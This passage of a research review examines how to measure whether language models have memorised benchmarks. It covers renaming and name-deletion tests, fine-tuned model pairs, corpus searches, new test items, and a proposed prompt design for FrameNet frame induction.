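In 78 of the 111 tasks, the file required at least one name that the description did not state. A model could guess some of the original names, such as TypeOK, because TLA+ authors use them by convention, but it could not guess the replacements.

### How much of the fall came from grading

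Claude Opus 4.8 was correct on 28.3% of attempts at the original tasks and 18.2% of attempts at the renamed ones. The average fall per task was 10.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 15.7. GPT-5 fell from 9.2% to 7.0%, a difference of 2.2 points (−0.4 to 4.7). From these scores alone, a tester would probably have concluded that Opus had memorised part of the benchmark.

On the 78 tasks with unstated names, Opus went from 11.3% to zero. On the other 33, it went from 68.5% to 61.2%, a fall of 7.3 points with an interval from −2.4 to 18.2. Weighting the two falls by the number of tasks gives

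(78/111) × 11.3 + (33/111) × 7.3 ≈ 7.9 + 2.2 = 10.1

Almost eight of the ten points therefore came from tasks that no model could pass after the renaming.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same outputs by behaviour. Their new grader tries to match the variables in the model's specification to those in the reference, regardless of their names. It then checks that the model's system does nothing the reference system would not do, and that the reference system does nothing the model's system would not do. Without the second check, a system that never moves would pass. The grader accepted all 90 renamed references it could handle and rejected all 105 specifications whose behaviour Bisharat and colleagues had deliberately altered.

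On those 90 tasks, Opus's score fell by 10.4 points (4.7 to 16.9) when graded by name. When graded by behaviour, it fell by 3.1 points (−0.9 to 7.3), from 38.4% on the original tasks to 35.3% on the renamed ones. GPT-5's score fell by 2.4 points when graded by name and by 0.0 (−3.6 to 3.3) when graded by behaviour. All five of Opus's attempts at the renamed barrier task failed when graded by name and passed when graded by behaviour.

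The smaller falls do not prove that nothing remained. The interval for Opus includes a loss of up to seven points. The behaviour grader also wrongly rejects some outputs, such as those that write TRUE and FALSE where the reference has 1 and 0. If every output that passed only by name counted as correct, Opus's fall would be 5.1 points (0.4 to 10.2), though this would also credit some outputs that behave differently from the reference. GPT-5 was correct on only 10.9% of its attempts in both versions, so its score had little room to fall. Its result passed an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, but the permitted margin of five points is almost half of its score.

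Grading by name may also depend partly on memory. When an original task didn't state the names it required, a model had to supply them itself to pass. On the 64 such tasks that both graders cover, 12.5% of Opus's original attempts passed by name, compared with 22.8% by behaviour. We can't tell from these scores whether Opus guessed conventional names or remembered published ones.

Bisharat and colleagues also looked for signs of memory by giving Opus the first 40% of each published file and asking it to continue. For 46 of the 111 files, the continuation shared at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with the real text. But this also happened with 25 of the renamed files, which had never been online, because TLA+ specifications share a lot of standard text. After renaming, scores fell by 8.7 points on the 46 tasks with long matches and by 11.1 points on the others. If memory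 caused the fall, one would expect the tasks with long matches to lose more.

### Training two copies on different halves

Measuring what memory contributes requires knowing which tasks a model has seen. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows this for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, so Bisharat and colleagues fine-tuned other models on known tasks. They split the 111 test tasks at random into halves of 55 and 56, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half. They did the same with Gemma 4 31B. All four copies also trained on 292 other TLA+ tasks. Each test task was then familiar to one copy of each model and new to the other.

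This design makes it possible to compare two falls. Let *c* be the success rate on task *s* with the original names and *r* the rate with the new ones. The *difference in differences* is

DiD = (1/n) Σₛ [(cₛ − rₛ) for the copy that saw task s − (cₛ − rₛ) for the copy that did not]

The fall on unseen tasks measures how much new names lower scores when the model has not been fine-tuned on the task. Subtracting it from the fall on seen tasks leaves the part that depends on the model having seen those tasks. Gemma's success rates, graded by behaviour, are as follows.

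| | Original names | New names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in fine-tuning | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 |
| Not seen | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| Advantage of having seen the task | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The difference in differences is 4.9 − 1.3 = 3.6 points. The bottom row gives the same result, because the advantage of having seen a task shrank from 8.0 points to 4.4.

Qwen's score on unseen tasks fell by 4.9 points when the names were replaced (interval 2.0 to 8.4). Its advantage from training was 7.6 points with the original names and 4.2 with the new ones, a drop of 3.3 when calculated before rounding. Qwen's score on seen tasks therefore fell by about 8.2 points, and more than half of that fall would have occurred without any training on them. Gemma's score on unseen tasks fell by 1.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.0 to 4.9, so the new names may not have lowered its score at all.

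The effect of memory on the success rates is uncertain, because the intervals for the difference in differences include zero for both Qwen (−0.2 to 7.3) and Gemma (−0.9 to 8.2). Under grading by name, the estimates are 3.5 (0.4 to 6.9) for Qwen and 5.8 (1.5 to 10.5) for Gemma, and neither interval includes zero. Having seen a specification should help more under grading by name, because a model can reproduce the unstated names.

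Bisharat and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure, the log-probability that each copy of a model assigned to each token of the reference specification. With the original names, the average was 0.34 higher in the Qwen copy that had seen the task than in the copy that had not. With the new names, it was 0.18 higher. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, training on the task made each token about 40% more probable on average with the original names and about 20% more probable with the new ones. The advantage shrank by 0.16 on average (interval 0.13 to 0.19), and it shrank on all 110 tasks tested. For Gemma, it shrank by 0.15. Part of Qwen's loss was on keywords and symbols that the renaming had not changed, so the original names were also helping the model recall the text around them.

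These results put numbers on the earlier formula for a name-removal test, in which recall adds *r* points and the remaining cues preserve a share *c* of it. (Here *r* and *c* have their earlier meanings, not those in the formula for DiD.) Two further terms are necessary, *k* for the cost of unfamiliar names and *g* for losses caused by the grader:

fall = r × (1 − c) + k + g

Grading by behaviour is meant to make *g* zero. For Gemma, *r* is 8.0, *c* is 4.4/8.0 = 0.55 and *k* is 1.3, which gives the observed fall of 4.9. For Qwen, *r* is 7.6, *c* is also 0.55 and *k* is 4.9. These estimates are rough, but the fall in score can evidently both overstate and understate a model's reliance on memorised training data. Renaming lowered Qwen's score even on tasks it had not seen, and it left both models with more than half of the advantage they had gained from training.

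The experiment probably doesn't closely match ordinary contamination, because the copies were trained on each specification three times alongside the exact description used in the test. When Bisharat and colleagues trained other copies of Qwen on the specification files alone, as a developer might by collecting public code, the advantage was only 2.7 points, with an interval that included zero. But fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, and may produce weaker memorisation than full training.

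Random strings use more tokens than normal names, so renamed outputs were slightly more likely to hit the length limit. This doesn't explain Qwen's drop in score, which was even larger (9.8 points) on the 43 tasks where no output was cut short. But all the copies had trained on 292 specifications with normal names, so random names may have been especially unfamiliar to them. Frontier models might handle such names better or worse.

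### Which causes apply to deleting one word

Memory, name-based grading and unfamiliar names all contributed to lower scores in *ALIAS*, but these causes don't apply equally when a tester deletes "FrameNet" from a prompt.

Memory can cause scores to fall in both tests, but deleting a single word leaves far more cues than changing a median of 11 names per specification. The deletion could therefore miss an even larger share of the recall than the renaming in *ALIAS* did.

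Grading can also lower scores after a name is deleted, if the benchmark requires exact labels. The problem is less severe than in the renamed TLA+ tasks, because the answer key still contains real labels that a model may know. It mostly disappears if the prompt lists the permitted labels. In frame induction, the score, like grading by behaviour, doesn't depend on what anything is called, so unstated labels can't explain Llama's 19.6-point fall.

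The FrameNet test deletes a word without adding a random string, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar names. But a deletion can remove information the model needs, as happened when the eclipse question lost "Earth" and "Sun". For the untrained Llama, that information may have been the expected form of the answer. Testing a copy of Llama that had never encountered FrameNet would show how much deleting the word lowers the score when memory plays no part, as the unseen tasks did for Qwen and Gemma.

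## Checking for memory by other means: name-only questions, corpus search and new items

Few researchers could afford to train a copy of Llama without FrameNet, but they can check a name-removal result more cheaply. They can give a model only the name and see what it produces, search the training data if the developer has published it, or write new test items that cannot be in the training data. These checks often give conflicting results, partly because some detect stored material and others detect whether the model performs better because of it.

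### Storing an item and profiting from it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured storage and benefit separately. They trained versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled benchmark examples, which included one half of the test items but not the other. A contaminated item looked like "I love it! 1", where 1 is the label for a positive sentence. They then fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's training set in the usual way and calculated two differences:

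mem = accuracy at filling in the label of seen items − the same for unseen items, before fine-tuning

expl = accuracy on the task for seen items − the same for unseen items, after fine-tuning

The name *expl* is short for exploitation. Chance alone decided which items a model saw, so a reliable difference must come from exposure.

Most of the experiments used SST-5, a set of sentences labelled for sentiment on a five-point scale. When each contaminated item appeared 200 times, *mem* reached 60 points and *expl* almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, *mem* was 15 points and *expl* was less than one, so the model had stored many of the labels but gained almost nothing from them.

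The opposite also happened when Magar and Schwartz put the contaminated items in the first third of the training text. In that case, *expl* rose as high as 17 points and exceeded *mem*. Asking this model for the labels directly would have understated how much seeing them in training helped it. When the items came last, *mem* stayed fairly high and *expl* disappeared.

These models were small, and 100 copies of a test item is a lot. But *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar gap in newer models, which did not always answer leaked questions correctly. One suggested reason is that training on a text does not teach a model to choose between answer options. The study therefore calls leakage "strong" only if the model also answers the leaked question correctly. Even then, a correct answer doesn't show that the leak helped,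 because the model might have answered correctly without it.

In the formula for a name-removal test, *r* is the number of points that recall adds to the score, so it corresponds to *expl*. The 8.0 points that Gemma gained in *ALIAS* from having seen a task are the same kind of measurement. Most checks available to outsiders are closer to *mem*. They can show that recall was possible, but not how much it added to the score.

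### Giving the name and withholding the task

In the reverse of a name-removal test, researchers give the model the name without the task and check what information it can produce about the resource.

Chundru and colleagues asked three models to define FrameNet's frames from their names, without example sentences or lists of words. They then used the definitions in frame identification, a task in which a model chooses the right frame for a word from several candidates. In a sentence about an organisation that "served 346 children and 125 families", the candidates for "served" include Assistance, which is correct, and Capacity, which applies when a dish serves four people.

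Llama 3.1 8B made all the choices. It was given the definitions without the frames' names, and its accuracy depended on who had written the definitions.

| Source of the definitions | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| FrameNet | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o's definitions worked slightly better than FrameNet's own. Chundru and colleagues conclude that language models encode knowledge of frame semantics, but this knowledge need not come from FrameNet. Many frame names describe what the frame covers, so anyone could write a usable definition of "Text_creation" from the name alone. A better test would use names such as "Losing", whose FrameNet meaning, unlike the ordinary one, excludes lost contests. A definition with the same exclusion would suggest that the model had learned FrameNet's categories.

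Writing a definition is also much easier than reconstructing the resource. *FrameBench* cites an earlier benchmark, NutFrame, on which models still had difficulty deriving explicit frame structures.

Another result from Chundru and colleagues is relevant to the untrained Llama's 19.6-point fall in the FrameNet experiment. When Llama saw the candidate frames' names without definitions, its accuracy was 59.9% if it had to write out the correct name and 80.1% if it only had to pick a letter. Five demonstrations raised its accuracy at writing out the name to 79.1%. The answer format alone therefore made a difference of about 20 points, since the model and the candidates were the same. This makes the format explanation of Llama's fall more plausible, although the comparison is loose because Chundru and colleagues used a different task and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

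### When recall and renaming disagree

A model can give a partly correct definition from general knowledge, but it can't work out a password that way. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used this difference in a study of reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled programs without their source code. The study used 88 "capture-the-flag" challenges from two public collections, picoCTF and NYU-CTF. In each challenge, the solver receives a program and has to recover a secret string, the flag, hidden in it.

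To test recall, Benkraouda and colleagues gave the models only the description of each challenge and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, which would be two out of 27. No model produced a complete flag on NYU-CTF. The researchers also counted answers that shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag, but these partial matches are weaker evidence of recall, because a flag may contain an ordinary word that a model could guess from the description.

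They also renamed the challenges that a model had solved and had the model try them again with the program and all its tools. The table compares the two tests.

| Model | Partial recall, picoCTF | Fall after renaming, picoCTF | Partial recall, NYU-CTF | Fall after renaming, NYU-CTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.9% | 4 points | 3.3% or less | 7.7 points |
| Codex | 18.5% | 5 points | 3.3% or less | 18.8 points |
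| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 5 points | 3.3% or less | 30.0 points |

The recall test suggests that the models had memorised picoCTF and not NYU-CTF, whereas the renaming results alone would suggest the opposite. Paraphrasing the descriptions gave the same pattern as renaming, with falls of at most 5 points on picoCTF and up to 25 on NYU-CTF.

Benkraouda and colleagues attribute the falls to the models' reliance on surface cues. Luck is another likely cause, as in the bug-fixing study by De Koning and colleagues. Each model had one attempt at each challenge, and only the challenges it solved went into the renaming test, so some lucky successes could have failed on a second attempt even without renaming. More of the successes on NYU-CTF were probably lucky, because it is the harder collection. The samples were also small, and GPT-5's fall of 30 points could be six challenges out of 20.

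The small drops on picoCTF also don't rule out a role for memory. Each renamed challenge still included the program and the original description, and Opus had produced some of the flags from the description alone.

### How much a title gives away

A name-only question needs a baseline, because the name itself contains information. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) had a natural baseline. It studied whether language models can come up with the ideas of future research papers, so it had to exclude papers the models already knew.

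In one test, Claude Opus 5 was given the titles of 849 machine-learning papers published between May 2023 and August 2026 and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. If a title contained a colon, only the part before it was used, since subtitles often describe the method. Another model compared each answer with a summary of the real paper and scored the agreement from 0 to 100.

The average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. Titles are unlikely to have become that much less informative within a month, and the drop roughly coincides with the end of the model's training data. Wen and colleagues excluded any paper on which one of their models scored 80 or more.

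The scores on the 87 papers kept for the final test, all from May 2026 or later, suggest how much a model can infer from a title. Opus 5 averaged 22.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.3. These averages exclude the papers above the threshold, so the true baseline may be a little higher. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 1.5, perhaps because it guessed less often, so a low score on a name-only question doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the information.

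FrameNet's annotations are so old that there is no later set of frames for testing how well a model can define a frame it has never encountered.

### Test items that nobody asked for

Some models reproduce benchmark items without being asked for them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let the model keep writing after it had answered, and searched the extra text for other items from the same test set. An item counted only if its complete question and reference answer both appeared in the extra text and neither was in the prompt.

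Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% respectively. In one example, ERNIE solved a HumanEval problem and then produced the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". The printed prompt contains only Python code, so the model recalled the benchmark's contents without being given its name.

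Such output is strong evidence of storage, but the study also uses it to correct the scores, computing an "Anti-Hack" score that counts every leaked item as wrong. This lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and its HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. The correction assumes that the model would have failed every item it had memorised, which is very unlikely for HumanEval, a set of short and mostly easy problems. In Magar and Schwartz's terms, the correction treats *mem* as if it were *expl*. The Anti-Hack score is better understood as the model's score when it gets no credit for anything it could recite.

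The same study asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that works as an agent, to list the instructions it had received for various computer tasks. On 34 of 66 tasks, the list included at least one rule that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, according to an automatic judge. The earlier Kimi K3 did this on six. When the task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro gave the permitted range of all four voices, which the instructions never mentioned. It may have known these ranges from general knowledge, because harmony textbooks give standard ones. The large difference between the two versions is harder to explain that way.

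### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it for the test items. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, estimates that 24% of MMLU questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. Both are open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Finding a test item in the training data still doesn't show that it raised the model's score. OLMo 2's seven-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions in its training data than on the rest. But Mistral-7B, which came out before OLMo 2's data existed, scored 5.4 points higher on the same questions. Mistral's own training data may also have contained them, or they may be easier. Comparing found items with other items can't separate these explanations, because the leaked questions weren't a random sample.

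In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) searched the late-stage training data for the next version of the model and found entire validation and test sets, many of them in public collections of training exercises built from benchmarks. For a cleaner comparison, they then trained one model on 100 billion tokens of the original data and another on the same amount with the benchmark material removed.

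Removing the benchmark data from training substantially lowered the scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension benchmarks, and on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. Some of the decline may be due to less practice at the task rather than the loss of memorised answers, because Ettinger and colleagues removed the benchmarks' training examples as well as their test items, including more than 60,000 from DROP.

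Other scores hardly changed. Both models scored close to zero on a set of difficult programming problems, and both were already near the maximum on an easier multiple-choice version of SQuAD. A leak can't raise a score much if the task is far too hard for the model or there is little room for improvement.

The GSM8K result is more surprising. The whole benchmark had leaked into the training data, yet the model trained without the leaked problems scored higher. Ettinger and colleagues cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, who had observed the same thing. The leaked problems were formatted differently from those in the evaluation, so training on them taught the model a way of answering that didn't match the test.

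FrameNet could be a similar case. Its web pages pair sentences with labels in several layouts, none resembling Yano and colleagues' template. A model might have stored many of the labels but gained little from them when prompted with that template. A corpus search can't show whether Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 stored the labels, because Google and Meta published the models' weights but not their training data.

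### Models built with and without the test items

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models that let researchers study leaks under controlled conditions. They trained the "standard" model in each pair on English text alone, and the "perturbed" model on the same text with inserted material, including items from MMLU, PopQA, HellaSwag and other benchmarks. They chose at random whether to insert each item and how often, up to 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that already contained some of the material, so that the number of insertions would be close to the number of times each item actually appeared in the training text.

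This design lets a researcher compare the two models' scores on the same items, or compare one model's scores on items it saw 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the leaked items were easier to begin with, which the MMLU comparison could not do. The models have one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, much more than Magar and Schwartz used but still far less than a commercial model uses.

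Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, so a text repeated the same number of times is memorised less strongly in a larger corpus. They also found that models can forget material they saw only early in training. Magar and Schwartz's models benefited most from early contamination, which seems to conflict with the finding about forgetting. But the two studies used different kinds of model, and Magar and Schwartz also found that direct recall of the labels was not highest when the contamination came early.

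Hubble could help with the format problem in GSM8K. Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, into the training data in two forms, one with the correct word filling the blank and the other as a multiple-choice question. Testing both forms could show how far memory of an item in one format helps with the same item in the other.

### Removing words from inference benchmarks

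Researchers have less need to know what the training data contains if they can write new test items after it was collected. In 2023, some used new sentences to test language models on meaning-representation parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal description of its meaning. The most detailed recent study to use new items also examines deleted words.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier work had shown that models do surprisingly well on MNLI, a popular benchmark for this task, even when all the nouns are removed. The models might recognise the altered items from training, or the remaining words might be enough to indicate the answer. For example, removing the noun from the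 invented hypothesis "The museum never opened" leaves "The never opened". The word "never" still suggests a contradiction, because the people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used negation.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI with ANLI, a benchmark whose writers had to fool strong models and which therefore has fewer such hints. They measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived the deletion:

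R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on the original items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the model retained about 72% of its above-chance accuracy (R = 100 × 39.5/54.5). On ANLI, a version of RoBERTa retained only 24%.

The seven language models that answered directly showed the same contrast. Without nouns, they retained 36% to 70% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Its result is based on 400 items per benchmark and is not corrected for a problem that affected several of the other models.

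### Correcting for drift towards one answer

Deleting words can make a model give the same answer to many more items. When the nouns were deleted from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% for the intact items. Its accuracy fell partly because it favoured that answer, even though its scores for the possible answers still distinguished many of the items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this with *centred accuracy*. For each kind of deletion, they calculated the average score a model gave each answer over all items. They subtracted these averages from the scores for each item, then took the answer with the highest adjusted score as the model's choice.

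Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 for "neutral" and −2.0 for "contradiction", and one item has scores of −0.5 and −1.1. The raw scores favour "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2 and +0.9, so the answer becomes "contradiction". The model gave "contradiction" a much higher score than usual for this item, but its general preference for "neutral" hid that in the raw scores.

For DeepSeek, the correction raised the share of performance retained on MNLI from 22% to 49%. The method doesn't use the correct answers, but it works best when they are fairly evenly distributed across the labels. If 90% of the items were neutral, it would wrongly remove the model's preference for that label. It also requires the answer probabilities, which two of the eight models did not provide.

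A name-removal test can have the same problem. If deleting the name pushes a model towards one label, accuracy may fall without any loss of the knowledge the test is supposed to detect.

### Three indicators and 80 comparisons

If memory explained the results on MNLI, MNLI should show more signs of contamination than ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried three indicators.

In one test, Qwen3.8-27B had to guess a word hidden from each item. In tasks with two sentences, it was right 43% to 70% of the time, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could have copied it rather than remembered it. When only words that appeared nowhere else in the item were hidden, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and the rate for MNLI did not stand out from the rate for ANLI.

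They then looked at the least likely words in each item. A model tends to assign fairly high probability to even the unusual words in a text it was trained on. By this measure, OLMo 3 32B showed the strongest signs of having seen the first two rounds of ANLI. Those rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen the source text rather than the benchmark itself.

A search of OLMo 2's training data supported this. The data contained 13-word sequences from the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses from either benchmark appeared there only 1% to 4% of the time. The models were therefore less robust on the benchmark whose premises were more common in the training data.

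The researchers also checked whether, within each benchmark, items with a premise in the training data held up better than the others. They made 80 comparisons, covering four open models, four test sets and five kinds of deletion or shuffling. In seven of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but the differences went in both directions, and the average was −0.8 points. About four such results would be expected by chance if the comparisons were independent.

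This is good evidence that training on the premise did not help. It is weaker evidence about memory of complete items, because a premise from Wikipedia comes without the hypothesis or the label, and only 10 to 18 hypotheses per test set were in the training data, too few for a similar comparison. Another limitation is that the search covered OLMo 2's data, which is only a rough guide to what OLMo 3 was trained on and an even rougher guide for Qwen3.8 and Muse Glimmer, the other two open models.

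### The 368 new items

The most direct test used items that none of the models could have memorised. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two language models outside the evaluation wrote the hypotheses. These two models imitated MNLI's instructions and examples for some hypotheses, and had to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for others. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels matched those answers. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without its cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

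The table shows the percentage of above-chance performance that each model retained. The last two columns are for a version that kept only nouns and verbs, removing words such as "not" and "never".

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | New, MNLI style, no nouns | New, cue-free, no nouns | New, MNLI style, nouns and verbs only | New, cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
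| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models retained more on new items in the style of MNLI than on MNLI itself. If memory had protected them on MNLI, they should have done worse on the new items. When the nouns were deleted, they also retained more on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, though for DeepSeek the difference was only four points. When the cue words were deleted instead, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items.

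A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labels 54.3% of MNLI correctly, well above chance, so many of the labels are predictable without the premise. On the new MNLI-style items, removing the nouns lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on the pairs this classifier could solve than on the others. On MNLI itself, the same effect was clear for Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models. It was absent or reversed for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell by 9.2 points more on the pairs the classifier could solve.

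Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on MNLI comes from shortcuts in the dataset, not from memorisation, but say they can't rule out that the commercial models memorised MNLI. The new items also have weaknesses. Most had a single annotator, they were easier than the real benchmark, and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer.

The results are also consistent with a different kind of memory. A model could have learned from MNLI's published training examples that negation usually means contradiction, as RoBERTa did through fine-tuning. That knowledge would help as much with new MNLI-style items as with old ones. New items can therefore rule out memory of particular test items, but not knowledge of a resource's patterns and conventions, such as FrameNet's label inventory.

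General knowledge can also keep a model's score high after material is deleted. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The questions contained few usable cues, and the researchers found no sign of memorisation, so the models most likely already knew the biomedical facts. So an unchanged score after a deletion can mean that the model didn't need the deleted material, whether or not it had memorised the benchmark.

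### Frame labels on other text

FrameNet has no set of new sentences like this, but other researchers have used its frames to label posts from the forum Yahoo! Answers. Chundru and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on this collection, called YAGS. Without fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 65.4%, compared with about 82% on sentences from FrameNet 1.5.

Memory of FrameNet's sentences could explain part of this gap, but an older system called FIDO, trained on FrameNet's labels, fell even further, from 91.3% to 70.5%. YAGS deliberately includes words and word senses that are missing from FrameNet, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of the text more than memory of the original sentences. YAGS also dates from 2017, so it is no longer new.

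### Before and after the training cutoff

Some benchmarks contain both old and new items, so a tester can compare a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training data ended. Lower accuracy on the newer items is a common sign of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, found that whether this drop appears depends on how the questions are written.

Researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn their theorems into 1,643 questions requiring several steps of reasoning. They tested eight models with different cutoff dates and found that accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). Contamination is usually inferred from a drop in accuracy after the cutoff, so by that reasoning there was no sign of it.

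They then made questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection by blanking out important terms. One abstract describes a new mathematical object "called the [blank] Schur process", and the missing word is "symplectic". The three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on questions from papers after the cutoff. On a similar set of papers from an earlier study, the drop for three other models was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

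Both tests used the same kind of source material, so the models' exposure to it can hardly explain why only one test showed a fall. Filling a blank rewards memory of the exact wording, whereas a rewritten question may not call up the original text, or may require reasoning that the text doesn't supply. Earlier work had found a clear fall after the cutoff on LiveCodeBench, but it disappeared when the same study rewrote the problems without changing the solutions.

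The title test by Wen and colleagues fits this pattern. It also used research papers, but it tested recall directly, so scores fell far more steeply than they did on the fill-in-the-blank test. A model that scores the same on material from before and after its training cutoff may therefore still have seen the older material.

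## Designing a name-removal test that can give an answer

The untrained Llama's score may have fallen without "FrameNet" because the name gave access to stored knowledge, or because it indicated what kind of answer to give. Testing more versions of the prompt might show which explanation is right. Corpus searches and new test items can't, because neither shows what effect the name has in the prompt. The design described here combines parts used in several studies, none of which proposes the whole.

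### Six versions of the prompt

Every version ends in "is", where Yano and colleagues take the embedding.

| Condition | Prompt | What it adds to the prompt with no name |
|---|---|---|
| No name | The frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is | Nothing (the baseline) |
| Real name | The FrameNet frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is | Everything the name contributes |
| Neutral word | The relevant frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is | An extra word in the same place |
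| Another resource | The PropBank frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is | A real resource with different labels |
| Invented name | The BrelmNet frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is | A hint that the answer comes from a fixed set of labels |
| Description | Each type of situation has a short name, usually one to three words, with no "a" or "the" in front. The frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is | The form of the answer |

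The most useful comparison is between the real and the invented name. Both suggest a fixed set of labels, but a model can't have stored anything about a resource that doesn't exist. If "BrelmNet" raised Llama's score as much as "FrameNet" did, the gain would not require knowledge of FrameNet. However, "BrelmNet frame" looks enough like "FrameNet frame" that it could trigger recall of FrameNet. A second invented name without "Net" would help check for this.

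PropBank is an annotated corpus that numbers the senses of each verb, as in "lose.01". Using its name in the prompt tests whether the name of any well-known resource would have the same effect. But PropBank's labels contain the verb, so its name might lead a model to group sentences by verb. Grouping by verb alone can score far higher than the untrained Llama did with one-step clustering, so the score alone could mislead, and the tester needs to look at the groups as well.

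The test should also include a prompt that adds "FrameNet" to the description. If the name still raises the score when the prompt already specifies the form of the answer, it must be contributing something other than that form. The description is a statement instead of an instruction because some models have not been trained to follow instructions. Yano and colleagues used an instruction-trained version of Gemma but list Llama without that label, so a lack of instruction training might be another reason Llama depended more on the name.

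Both models have public weights, so the tester can also look at the most likely next words after "is". If including the name only replaces "a" and "the" with short labels of any kind, that favours the format explanation, but if FrameNet's own labels appear, such as Finish_competition for lost contests, that favours recall.

### Crossing the name with demonstrations and labels

The effect of a name can depend on what else is in the prompt. For Llama's one-step scores, it was 19.6 points without demonstrations and 0.1 with twenty. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects:

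(28.4 − 8.8) − (58.3 − 58.2) = 19.6 − 0.1 = 19.5

Including the name raised the F-score by 19.5 points less when the prompt contained demonstrations. A tester who had run only prompts with demonstrations would have found no effect and missed the very large one that appeared without them. A one-point gain in F-score does not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, but the contrast is just as clear in ratios. Including the name multiplied the score by 3.2 without demonstrations and by 1.0 with them.

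The demonstrations both show the form of the answer and contain real FrameNet labels, so the interaction can't be used to tell which of these made the name redundant. Separating them requires demonstrations with other labels. Mishra and colleagues used a crossed design that this test could follow. They varied the definitions and the demonstrations' labels independently while keeping the demonstration texts and their order fixed, although all their labels came from the original set.

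Placeholders such as "Category_7" would be a bad choice for frame induction. The embedding at "is" reflects the expected next word, and after twenty such demonstrations that word would be "Category" for every sentence. New descriptive phrases avoid this problem. For example, "Text_creation" could become "producing writing" and "Change_posture" "moving the body", with the same phrase used for the same frame throughout. The lower-case letters and spaces also remove FrameNet's typical formatting.

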